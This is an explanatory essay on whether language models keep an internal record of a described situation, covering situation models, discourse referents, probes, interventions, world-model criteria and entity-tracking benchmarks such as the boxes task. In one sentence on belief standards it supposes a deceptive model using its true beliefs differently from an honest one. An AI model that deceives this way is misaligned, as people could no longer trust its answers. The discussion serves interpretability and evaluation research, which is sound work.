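# Evidence that a language model keeps an internal representation of a situation

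## What it means to say a model tracks a situation

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To answer questions about a long document or write a long story, it has to work out how things stand at a given point, such as who has the letter by chapter nine or which clause of a contract still applies after the amendments. It could do this by keeping a situation representation, an internal record of the people and things in the described situation with their current properties and relations. It could also do it without such a record, by going back to the wording whenever a question comes up. Both methods can produce the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

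Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, use the example of a chest that contains a key and nothing else. The text goes on: you pick up the key. The chest is now empty, although no sentence says so, and a sentence in which you take an apple out of the chest can no longer follow. Researchers call this entity tracking: working out the current state of people and things after the changes that a text describes. (It is a separate matter whether a model can tell a test from real use, which AI safety researchers call situational awareness.)

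### Situation models and discourse referents

Psychologists asked about human readers first. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) describes how, until the early 1980s, most of them took understanding a text to mean building a mental record of the text itself. In 1983, two books, one by Johnson-Laird and one by van Dijk and Kintsch, turned attention to the situation that the text describes. Johnson-Laird called the reader's representation of that situation a mental model, and van Dijk and Kintsch called it a situation model. They held that readers build this representation as well as a record of the wording.

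In the best-known experiment, which predates the term, Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972) had people listen to sentences about turtles. Some heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Others heard the same sentence with "beside" in place of "on". A later recognition test changed "beneath them" to "beneath it". If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the altered sentence describes the same scene. If they are beside the log, it describes a different one. People who had heard "on" often mistook the altered sentence for the original, but people who had heard "beside" rarely did. Memory of the layout can explain this difference, but memory of the wording cannot, because the wording changed in the same way for both groups.

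Zwaan and Radvansky describe reading as continual updating. The reader builds a current model of what the present clause describes, then merges it into an integrated model of everything so far. The complete model ends up in long-term memory. In their example, Peter takes the elevator to the fifth floor in the first sentence and goes to talk to his professor in the second. At the first sentence, the reader creates an entry for Peter. At the second, the reader links "he" and the goal of the visit to that entry and creates another for the professor. Such links involve at least five dimensions: time, space, causation, goals and characters.

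People do not always track every part of a situation. Singer and Halldorson found that readers told to proofread stopped inferring characters' motives, and Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers keep track of space unless asked to. Readers also make mistakes when they try. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people short stories about objects that characters carry from place to place, and asked where one object ended up. Accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects moving among three places. Requiring a model to track situations without error would therefore hold it to a higher standard than human readers meet.

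Linguists came to the same idea from grammar. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Karttunen imagined a device that reads a text, stores the content and answers questions about it. He conceded that nobody could build one yet. At a minimum, he argued, it would need a file with a record for every individual in the text, containing whatever the text says about that individual. Most of the paper concerns when to open a record. "Bill has a car" opens one for the car, so the text can continue "It is black". That continuation makes no sense after "Bill doesn't have a car", which doesn't open a record. Karttunen said that "a car" in the first sentence sets up a discourse referent. A discourse referent can also be set up for something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn. If the text reports that Bill says he saw a lion on the street, the device has to keep the world according to Bill separate from the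 world according to the speaker.

In the early 1980s Irene Heim and Hans Kamp independently turned this into formal theories. Heim pictured a stack of file cards. Her rule, which Fraurud (1990), in *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse*, quotes, was to start a new card for an indefinite phrase such as "a car" and to update an old card for a definite one such as "the car". Kamp's version has the hearer build a structure with two parts, a list of discourse referents and a list of conditions on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) gives the case of "A farmer chased a donkey", which yields

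[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

If the next sentence is "He caught it", the hearer matches "he" with x and "it" with y, and adds caught(x, y).

Li and colleagues adopted a related theory because experimenters can check the facts it yields one by one. They define a situation as a complete specification of every entity's properties and relations, and an information state as the set of situations that fit the text so far. A proposition is true in all of those situations, false in all of them, or unknown. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes it false that the chest contains an apple, even though the sentence doesn't mention apples. It leaves unknown whether someone has eaten the apple. The theory specifies what a record of the situation would have to contain, but whether a particular machine has one depends on how the machine works.

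### How a transformer reads a text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads fetch information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector and leave the rest of it in place. The running vector is called the residual stream. For the token at position *i*, after layer *ℓ*, it is

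$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{(k)} + f_i^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a_i^{(k)}$ is what layer *k*'s attention heads add, and $f_i^{(k)}$ is what that layer's feed-forward network adds. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

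*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that an attention head reads the streams at the current and all earlier positions, weights some of them more than others, and writes the result into the current stream. A head in a later layer can read what an earlier one wrote. For example, at the token "1" in "the key is in Box 1", an early head might write that the nearby object is a key, and a later head could read this when a question mentions Box 1. This would be one way to link the key to its own box rather than the coin's. Researchers call this kind of link binding.

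Information in such a model flows only from left to right. The vector at the word "key" in the first sentence stays as it is, whatever happens to the key later on. Heim's clerk can cross out a line on an old card, but a transformer of this kind has to write any new entry at a later token and then favour it over the old one. (The models that Li and colleagues studied, BART and T5, have encoders in which a token can also draw on the words after it, so an early token there can carry a later state.)

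The other consequence, which matters more for the evidence, is that every earlier token stays open to attention within the length of text the model can take in. The listeners in the turtle experiment no longer had the sentence in front of them, so they must have stored whatever they knew about it. A transformer asked about page three can still attend to that page, find the relevant sentences and work out the answer then, without having kept a running record. A right answer therefore does not by itself show that the model had stored a state. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and attention can reach those steps too.

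Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, test whether a model builds the state as it reads or works it out on demand. If it builds the state as it reads, its activations at the end of the text should contain the state of every entity (the global state), whichever one the question is about. If it works on demand, they should contain only the state of the entity in question (a local state). Their results favoured the on-demand hypothesis in the models they tested.

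A probe is one of two tools for testing whether a model tracks a situation. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one fact, such as which box holds the key, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new texts, and does better than controls that rule out the possibility that it learned the task by itself, the activations contain that information.

In an intervention, a researcher replaces or erases part of a model's activations while the model runs. If the output then changes as the researcher predicted, the model uses the information in that part.

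### A key, a coin and two boxes

A right answer can easily mislead, as a small example shows. The example is a simplified version of Kim and Schuster's widely used boxes task, which has seven boxes and a longer list of changes.

The key is in Box 1 and the coin is in Box 2. Move the key to Box 2. Remove the coin from Box 2. Put the coin in Box 1.

| Point in the text | Box 1 | Box 2 | In neither box |
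|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | key | coin | – |
| After the key moves to Box 2 | – | coin, key | – |
| After the coin leaves Box 2 | – | key | coin |
| After the coin goes into Box 1 | coin | key | – |

Suppose a program ignores every change and repeats the initial state. When asked where the coin is, it answers Box 2, which is correct at the start and still correct after the key has moved. By the end of the text, its answers for both objects are wrong because the key and the coin have swapped boxes. Copying the opening description gives the right answer whenever no change has affected the box in question, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports those items separately.

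A program that outputs the last box mentioned with the object does much better. At the end of the text, it correctly places the key in Box 2 and the coin in Box 1. It is wrong at only one point in the text, just after the coin leaves Box 2, when it still outputs Box 2 although the coin is in neither box.

Asking what a box contains is harder. After the key has moved, Box 2 holds the coin and the key, but the opening description places only the coin there, and the sentence about the move places only the key there. This case is non-trivial because neither repeating the initial state nor reading a single phrase gives the answer. A program could still answer correctly by applying the last-box rule to each object in turn. A model may also have learned a shortcut that the test's designers did not think to rule out.

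The coin comes back in the last step of the example because Tang and colleagues found that one of their models, CodeLlama-13B, often left objects out of its answer when they had been removed and then returned, as if removal were permanent.

### Four claims

"The model tracks the situation" can mean at least four things, which say progressively more about what goes on inside.

1. The model answers correctly. At each point in the text, it can say where the key and the coin are.
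2. The state is available in its activations. A probe can read from them that the key is in Box 2.
3. The model uses the state. If a researcher alters the part of the activations that places the key in Box 2 so that it indicates Box 1, the model's answer changes to Box 1.
4. The model keeps one coherent state and updates it. A single record covers both boxes and both objects, changes with each sentence, and serves every question about them.

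Question-answering tests bear directly on correct answers, and the last-box rule shows how little a good score may say about anything further.

A probe can show that information is available inside a model, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will answer well. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) gave models 25 pairs of stories. One version in each pair contained a contradiction, such as a strict vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. Probes at the end of the critical sentence told the two versions apart about 80% of the time. Yet when asked to rate coherence out of seven, Llama 3.1 8B gave the coherent stories 6.26 on average and the contradictory ones 6.03. The probes also did much worse by the end of the story, though the information was not necessarily lost. The researchers point out that it may have stayed at the earlier token, where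 attention could still reach it, so a probe's failure at one token is weak evidence about the others.

Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations. Tang and colleagues used a probe to read from CodeLlama-13B's activations that an object had been removed from a box, both at the word for the object and at the number of the box. When they erased this signal at the object, the model went back to listing the object among the box's contents. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, even though the probe could read it there too.

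To show that a model's record of a situation is coherent, a researcher has to show that changing one fact in it also changes every answer that depends on that fact. Suppose a researcher changes the key's location in the supposed record from Box 2 to Box 1. The answers to "Where is the key?", "What is in Box 2?" and "Is Box 1 empty?" should all change to match. If only the first answer changes, the model has probably stored a separate fact for that question, or the intervention has just made it more likely to say "Box 1". To show that the model updates the state as it reads, a researcher would also have to find the whole state after each sentence, before a question singles out a box. Contradictions in a model's long stories and conversations are only limited evidence against a coherent state, because a model may hold the right state and fail to use it when it writes the next sentence.

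## Proposed criteria for an internal representation

Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed criteria for testing claims like these experimentally. The most formal are those of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (a different Li from the one behind the chest example). "World model" often means more than a representation of a situation. Quanta Magazine, for example, described it in 2025 as something an AI system could use to try out decisions before acting on them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only a representation of the current situation.

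### A simple map from activations to the state

One proposal treats a network as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs and splits it at some layer, so that $f = f_2 \circ f_1$. First $f_1$ turns the input into activations, then $f_2$ turns the activations into the output.

| Symbol | General meaning | In the two-box story |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the world behind the data | the boxes and objects, with everything that happens to them |
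| $\alpha$ | observation, which turns the world into data | writing the story down |
| $X$ | the input | the sentences |
| $f_1$ | the network up to the cut | the earlier layers |
| $Z$ | the activations at the cut | the vectors of all the tokens at that layer |
| $f_2$ | the network after the cut | the later layers |
| $Y$ | the output | the scores for the next token |
| $M$ | a simplified description of the world | the location of each object |
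| $\varphi$ | a map from the world to that description | looking in the boxes at the end |
| $g$ | a map from the activations to that description | a probe |

The network contains the world model $M$ if

$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

One way to get the description from the world is to look in the boxes. Another is to write the story down, run it through the earlier layers and apply the probe. The definition requires both methods to give the same result for every story. Suppose $M$ consists of six numbers, three for each object, with a 1 in the first, second or third position if the object is in Box 1, in Box 2 or in neither. If the key is in Box 2 and the coin is in Box 1 at the end of the story, the probe has to give (0, 1, 0) for the key and (1, 0, 0) for the coin. Real networks rarely meet this requirement exactly, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation as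 evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour.

Both maps have to be simple, or almost anything would qualify. A researcher who could choose any $\varphi$ could define the description as whatever $g$ produces. The probe could also do the tracking itself if $g$ were unrestricted, since a large enough classifier could work through the sentences and find the key even if the model had only passed the words along. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the activations of a model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, so the presence of information is too weak a test. Usually $g$ is linear, meaning that each number it produces is a weighted sum of the activations, and $\varphi$ is something a person could easily work out.

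### Learned, emergent and causal world models

Even with simple maps, a network can meet the definition without computing the state, because a simple map may be able to extract the state from the text itself. If every story ended with "The key is in Box 2" or "The key is in Box 1", a weighted sum of the words would give the key's location. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple map gives the same result directly from $X$.

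Structure found in a model's activations may already be present in its data. Researchers have found linear maps of the world's geography in the activations of language models, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map, so the finding does not by itself show that the models learned one. Inputs can also carry information about variables that were never recorded. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, $2n + 1$ successive readings of a single number from a system with $n$ variables are enough to reconstruct the dynamics of the whole system. A network that predicts the next reading might therefore appear to have discovered all the hidden variables when it had only kept its recent inputs.

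In the box stories, if the sentence that moves the key always comes in the same place, a simple map can read the box number from that position. If the number and order of the changes vary, a weighted sum of the words fails, because "Box 2" gives the key's location only when the sentence is about the key and no later sentence moves it. A linear map also has more features to combine when the activations have many more dimensions than the text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest replacing the trained layers with a random function and checking whether a probe does as well, which is similar to the control tasks that researchers use to check probes.

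A world model is emergent, in their terminology, if no simple map can recover it from the output. The term does not refer here to abilities that appear suddenly during training. If researchers train a network to list the contents of both boxes, they should expect to find those contents represented inside it. The condition also matters when a network is trained to predict the next word, although that task is less direct. After the prompt "The key is in Box", the model's scores for the next token already reveal the key's location, so a probe that finds the location at that point may have found only the upcoming answer. Finding the coin's location is stronger evidence of an internal representation, because the output doesn't contain it.

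A learned and emergent world model may still have no effect on what the model does. The activations could have two parts, one containing the state and another that the later layers actually read. The removal signal that Tang and colleagues could read at the box number, but could erase there without restoring the object to the answer, may have been idle in this way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if it determines the whole output. They consider this unlikely in a system like ChatGPT. Their weaker condition concerns one aspect of the output, $A$, which a function $h$ extracts from $Y$. The world model is causal if some function $\varphi_2$ from $M$ to $A$ satisfies

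$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

In the two-box story, $A$ could be the box that the model names when asked for the key. The equation then requires that the locations in $M$ be enough to predict the named box. On ordinary stories it can hold by coincidence, because a model that works out the answer without using $M$ will still name the box recorded there as long as both are right. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no actual input produces, which in practice means altering them. Their example is a neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network for predicting the text of Amazon reviews, whose activity followed the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron was therefore a causal world model, but an incomplete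 one because it didn't determine which character came next.

A model may meet all these conditions for some texts and not for others. For example, it could meet every condition on puzzles about boxes but fail them on novels. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this kind of representation a local world model, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. "Local" here refers to a range of texts, whereas in "local state" it refers to one entity.

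### Lookup tables, maps and orreries

A program could correctly predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, so they do not infer a world model from perfect performance. A table for the two boxes would need a row for every possible story. Each object can be in Box 1, in Box 2 or in neither, so there are only nine possible states at any point in a story. A story can start in any of them, and each change moves one of the two objects to one of the two places where it isn't, which makes four possible changes. There are therefore $9 \times 4^n$ stories with $n$ changes, or 576 with three changes and about ten trillion with twenty.

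Requiring $g$ to be linear doesn't exclude the table. If a separate light came on for each row of the table, a linear map could turn each light into the right locations, but it would need separate weights for every row. The map would then be a second copy of the table, and one fitted to some stories would be useless on the rest. To count as simple, a map must work on stories that the researcher did not use to fit it.

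The definition also leaves out the effects of actions, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set aside for later work. Entity tracking can't do without them. If $m_t$ is the state after $t$ changes and $a_t$ is the next change, a model that updates its record needs some rule $u$ such that

$$m_{t+1} = u(m_t, a_t)$$

A probe could read the correct state after every sentence, and so meet the definition each time, even if the model recomputed each state from the whole text.

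Andreas's lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024) sorts models by the questions they can answer. A map of the solar system shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, but not where either will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system with a crank, can show when the planets will next line up. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because its gears fix the orbits. Answering that question takes a full physical simulation. In the boxes example, a map would be one row of the table of states. An orrery would take a row and the instruction "Put the coin in Box 1" and produce the next row. A simulator could also work out what would have happened if someone had locked Box 1 first.

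Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree and places language models somewhere between maps and orreries (mechanical models of the solar system). Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, ranks a lookup table below a map and counts tracking who does what in a story as orrery-like. The orrery seems the right standard for a situation representation that a model updates as it reads.

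Distinguishing a shortcut from a record is harder. Andreas doubts that anyone can draw a hard line between a very good model of how words relate and a simulator of the world the words describe. For example, a program that follows the last-box rule by storing the last box mentioned with each object already has separate entries for the key and the coin, and it updates them as it goes. Adding a rule that "remove" clears an object's entry would correct the program's one error in this story.

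### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask the related question of when something inside a language model should count as a belief. They look for an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false and then helps determine the model's output. They propose four requirements, which a representation can each meet to varying degrees.

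Accuracy comes first because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. A probe for belief should be mostly right on questions whose answers the model ought to know. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negated statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original data.

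Coherence requires that the supposed beliefs fit together. If the probe marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false, and rephrasing the sentence should make no difference. We can check this without knowing the facts. For example, a coherent believer can't accept both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd. But a probe could also pass this test by tracking something other than the model's beliefs, such as what most Westerners believe or what is true in some imaginary world. Burns and colleagues trained probes mainly for coherence, and these too failed on negated sentences. In the two-box story, a record that is never updated after the opening sentence is coherent because it places the key in Box 1 and not in Box 2, but by the end it is wrong about both boxes.

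Uniformity means that the same method can read the representation across subjects. A probe that detects truth in sentences about numbers but not in sentences about cities would fail this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly for the researcher's convenience, and cite a finding by Marks and Tegmark that truth can lie in different directions for positive and negative statements about cities. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that networks may contain several kinds of representation in several formats. If so, a model that fails the uniformity criterion has no single record, but it may still have several partial ones.

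The use criterion requires the representation to function as a belief in producing the output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation probably influenced the recommendation. However, it is often hard to predict how a belief should affect the output, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently.

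Several of these problems are easier to handle when researchers look for a representation of a described situation rather than of truth in general. The story determines where the key is, so they can generate many stories with known answers and vary them to remove accidental correlations. What most Westerners believe is no longer a competing explanation, but researchers still have to rule out the initial state, the last box mentioned and any other cues in the sentences. They can also test more easily whether the model uses the representation, because changing the represented location of the key should change the answer in a predictable way.

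To be accurate, the representation must agree with the text, even where the text contradicts what the model learned about the world in training. Andreas describes a small model that kept representing a person called Anita as a nurse, regardless of what was in her biography. This might have been a fair guess about people called Anita, but it did not accurately represent the text.

Coherence is a more demanding criterion for a representation of a situation, because facts about the situation constrain each other in ways that logic alone does not settle. One key can't be in two boxes, and moving it from one to the other changes the contents of both. Andreas's group altered a model's activations at the name of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, so that the model wrote about him as an Apple executive. Andreas expected the model to still name Pichai if asked who runs Google, since the edit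 had not changed its representation of Google. He compared this to tearing a piece out of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to adjust.

A situation representation differs from general beliefs most in how it should change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one moment should relate to its beliefs at the next, and general beliefs, such as where Paris is, should mostly stay the same. A situation representation has to change whenever the text reports a change, and only where that change applies. After "Remove the coin from Box 2", the coin's entry has to change while the key's stays the same. A criterion for entity tracking needs to test both that the right entry changes and that the others don't.

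### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform its task. The activations must also be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

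Harding tests for information with a probe, whose error limits how much uncertainty can remain. If $L$ is the key's location and $h$ the activations, the information they share is

$$I(L;h) = H(L) - H(L \mid h)$$

where $H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the location beforehand and $H(L \mid h)$ is the uncertainty left once the activations are known. If the key is equally often in Box 1 and Box 2, $H(L)$ is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new stories shows that at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about where the key is.

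To show that a model uses a representation, Harding requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain of the property and leaves probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The model's output should then get worse in the expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, erasing whether the subject is singular or plural should move both towards 50%. A switch to "was" would also make the output worse, but it would show that the intervention had damaged something else. Likewise, erasing the key's location should make the model about equally likely to answer Box 1 or Box 2, without changing its answer about the coin.

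The third condition is that misrepresentation must be possible, because representations are meant to help explain errors. Some philosophers define information so that a state carries the information that the key is in Box 2 only if the key is there. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that equating representation with this kind of information would make misrepresentation impossible. Researchers could then never explain a wrong answer by a mistaken record of the key's location. Harding is especially interested in such explanations. In her example, the model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher tests this by correcting that one property in the activations and checking whether the classification improves.

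The same test would distinguish two causes of a wrong answer about the key's location. Suppose the key is in Box 2 at the end of the story, but the model answers "Box 1". If the model's record has the key in Box 1, changing the record to Box 2 should correct the answer. If the record already has the key in Box 2, the model failed to use it, and the record has no error to correct.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off the list of criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task. Herrmann and Levinstein call the misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, because anything that tags sentences as true or false can tag one wrongly. Likewise, a record with an entry for the key's location can always hold the wrong box. The condition therefore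 adds little to the other two in deciding what counts as a representation. Harding's correction test is still worth running, because it can show what went wrong in a particular lapse.

### The case for judging by behaviour alone

All these criteria require examining the model's internals. Philosophy and economics have a long tradition of inferring beliefs from what people say and do instead. Decision theorists such as Ramsey and Savage proved that if a person's choices are consistent enough, they reveal the person's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter assigns beliefs to a speaker by making the best overall sense of the speaker's words and actions. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that people successfully explained each other in terms of beliefs long before anyone could look into a brain.

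A defender of this view can add that good behaviour is harder to produce without a representation than the tic-tac-toe program suggests. A model that answers correctly about new stories with twenty changes can't be using the ten-trillion-row table, because the table wouldn't fit. Probes can also miss a state stored in a format that no simple map can read, in which case the internal criteria count against a model that tracks the story perfectly well. Behavioural tests can do much more than score answers. Vafa and colleagues' metrics compare a model's outputs across many sequences. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024) describes how these metrics revealed that a model that gave near-perfect driving directions in New York lacked an accurate map of the city.

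Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the behaviour of language models provides too little evidence, because models have no clear preferences, make no long-term plans and can't collect on a bet. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, since models now carry out long tasks as agents. Their other argument is as strong as it was then. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read and alter every activation, which nobody can do with a human brain.

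Behaviour also leaves the cause of a failure uncertain. In *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering through Computational Primitives*, Thompson (2026) tested a leading model that handles both images and text. It selected information well, but its performance collapsed when it had to propagate information. It performed dramatically better when it built and used an explicit memory. Thompson concluded that such models struggle to maintain state internally. That inference is reasonable, but an explicit memory might also help a model that holds the state and fails to use it.

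Whether behavioural tests are enough depends on what one wants to know. If the goal is reliable answers about contracts, a large and varied test on contracts is enough. Finding out whether the model keeps a record of the situation also requires evidence about its internals, because correct answers on long, varied stories rule out crude shortcuts but not the possibility that the model works out each state only when asked.

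| Criterion | Evidence it demands | In the two-box story |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | answers to new and varied questions | the model names the right box after any series of changes |
| Information, or accuracy | a simple probe that works on new texts | the probe finds the key in Box 2 |
| Learned | failure of an equally simple map on the text itself | a weighted sum of the words can't find the key |
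| Emergent | failure of a simple map on the output | the coin's location is readable while the model answers about the key |
| Causal, or use | an intervention with the predicted effect and no unrelated damage | moving the key to Box 1 in the activations changes the answer to Box 1 |
| Coherence | agreement among related readings and answers | the key's location matches the contents of both boxes |
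| Uniformity | one probe that works across subjects and wordings | the same method finds keys, coins and characters in novels |
| Misrepresentation | a correction that repairs a wrong answer | changing a mistaken Box 1 to Box 2 corrects the answer |
| Updating | correct states after new changes, including changes that follow an intervention | after the key's record changes to Box 1, emptying Box 1 removes the key |

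## Question-answering tests of entity tracking

Correct behaviour is the easiest of these criteria to test. When a program writes the story, the researcher knows where everything ends up and can mark the answers without looking inside the model. The difficulty is writing stories for which a model can't answer the questions correctly by some simpler method than following the changes.

### The boxes task

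Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced the boxes task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. The story of the key and the coin is a simplified version of this task. Each story has seven boxes and draws on a list of 100 objects that would fit in a box, such as a book or a rock. The opening puts an average of two objects in each box, and no box ever holds more than three. Twelve changes follow, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. A program generated 2,200 stories at random, choosing only changes that were possible at that point. After the opening and after each change, the model has to complete the sentence "Box N contains" for every box, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per story. An answer is correct only if it names everything in the box and nothing else.

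Kim and Schuster had found that shortcuts could explain most of the success in an earlier probing study, so they set four rules for their own test. The answers should not follow patterns that a model could have learned from ordinary text, such as eggs ending up in a bowl. No single word or phrase should give an answer away, so the stories never say "Empty Box 4", which would let a model ignore everything that had happened to Box 4 before. Any worked examples should share few words with the test items. Finally, a model should not be able to answer by recalling an example and swapping in new object names, so the researchers never used the same starting pattern of object counts across the boxes in both training and testing.

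Three variants make the task harder to shortcut:

- MoveContents adds the instruction "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which doesn't say what the contents are.
- AmbiRef includes pairs such as a big brain and a small brain, and drops the adjective when a box holds only one of them. To understand "Move the brain from Box 1 to Box 2", the model has to know which brain is in Box 1.
- AltForms words the examples and the test items differently. One set has cars and boxes, and the other has furbies and containers.

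MoveContents is especially useful because it lets an object change boxes in a sentence that doesn't mention the object, which makes the last-box rule fail. In the standard version, every change names both the objects and the boxes, so the rule, once corrected for removals, gives the right answer every time without any need to work out what a box held partway through the story.

The first results are now out of date. Kim and Schuster compared each model with a guesser that picks up to three objects at random from those that appeared in the same clause as the box. They reported results separately for boxes whose contents had changed and boxes whose contents matched the opening description. On the changed boxes, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 consistently beat the guesser. After seven changes to the same box, it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. GPT-3 and two sizes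 of Flan-T5, a smaller open model, mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5 did only slightly worse on AltForms, so it wasn't just copying the wording of the examples. On MoveContents and AmbiRef, it beat the guesser after a few changes, but its lead soon disappeared with more changes.

Later results for another model, Llama 7B, show how much separate reporting matters. The model answered correctly for 97.9% of the boxes that no change had affected and 4.3% of the others. It had almost no ability to track changes, though its combined score of 28.7% would suggest a weak one.

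Kim and Schuster also trained T5, the model underlying Flan-T5, on the task. It became nearly perfect on the standard version. The same network with random starting weights learned to predict that almost every box was empty, so T5's success depended on its earlier training on text. After training on stories with no more than two changes, T5 was still right more than 45% of the time on longer ones. When the stories included MoveContents or AmbiRef, nearly all its mistakes involved changes that a reader can interpret only by knowing the current state. These mistakes don't settle whether T5 kept a record of the state or relied on the last mention of each object. Relying on the last mention would produce the same mistakes, but such changes are also harder for a model that keeps a record.

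### Training on code

All the GPT-3.5 models that Kim and Schuster tested did better than all the GPT-3 models. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models, but not the GPT-3 models, on large amounts of computer code. Training on human feedback couldn't explain the gap, because one of the GPT-3.5 models hadn't received any. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained either group, and they may have differed in other ways.

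*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compares open models with versions that their developers trained further on code. The extra training consistently improved answers about boxes whose contents had changed in the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. It helped the smallest Llama 2 and Google's Gemma much less. DeepSeek's developers used two trillion tokens of code and Llama's used 500 billion, so model size and the amount of code may both matter.

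Further training on mathematics added little. For example, a 34-billion-parameter code model scored 45.5% on changed boxes, and a version with further training on mathematics scored 47.9%. However, some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so this isn't a fair comparison of mathematics with code. Instruction tuning helped models without extra code training but had mixed effects on the code models. The best score on changed boxes, 64.9%, came from a 70-billion-parameter model with both extra code training and instruction tuning.

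Training on code might help because predicting the next line of a program requires keeping track of each variable's value. Or it might help only because the boxes task looks like a program. A list of instructions about Box 0 to Box 6 is closer to code than to a novel, so a model could do well on the boxes task and still be bad at following what happens in a novel.

### People and short stories

Drożdż and Heilbron raised this objection and wrote stories that read more like ordinary prose. In a typical story, a woman tidying her room puts a postcard in a box, then notices a scarf in a basket and moves it to a drawer. She finds a watch in the drawer and puts that in the box too. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. An explicit question asks for an object's final location. An implicit question offers two continuations, only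 one of which has the character pick up the object from where it is. The researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives the two continuations, so the model doesn't have to state its choice.

They also tested 48 people on the first four levels, giving each person 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. As the stories became more complex, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on explicit questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on implicit ones. Complex stories are also longer, but people did no better on questions about objects mentioned more recently, so the problem seems to have been the number of things to follow. These scores are probably a little high because Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which removed seven people from the explicit results and five from the implicit ones.

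Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open models with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect at every level. On implicit questions, where guessing would give 50%, the accuracy of Pythia, a family of small open models, rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Pythia matched people at 410 million parameters, far fewer than the 13 billion that a model with Code Llama's amount of code training needed to do well on the boxes task.

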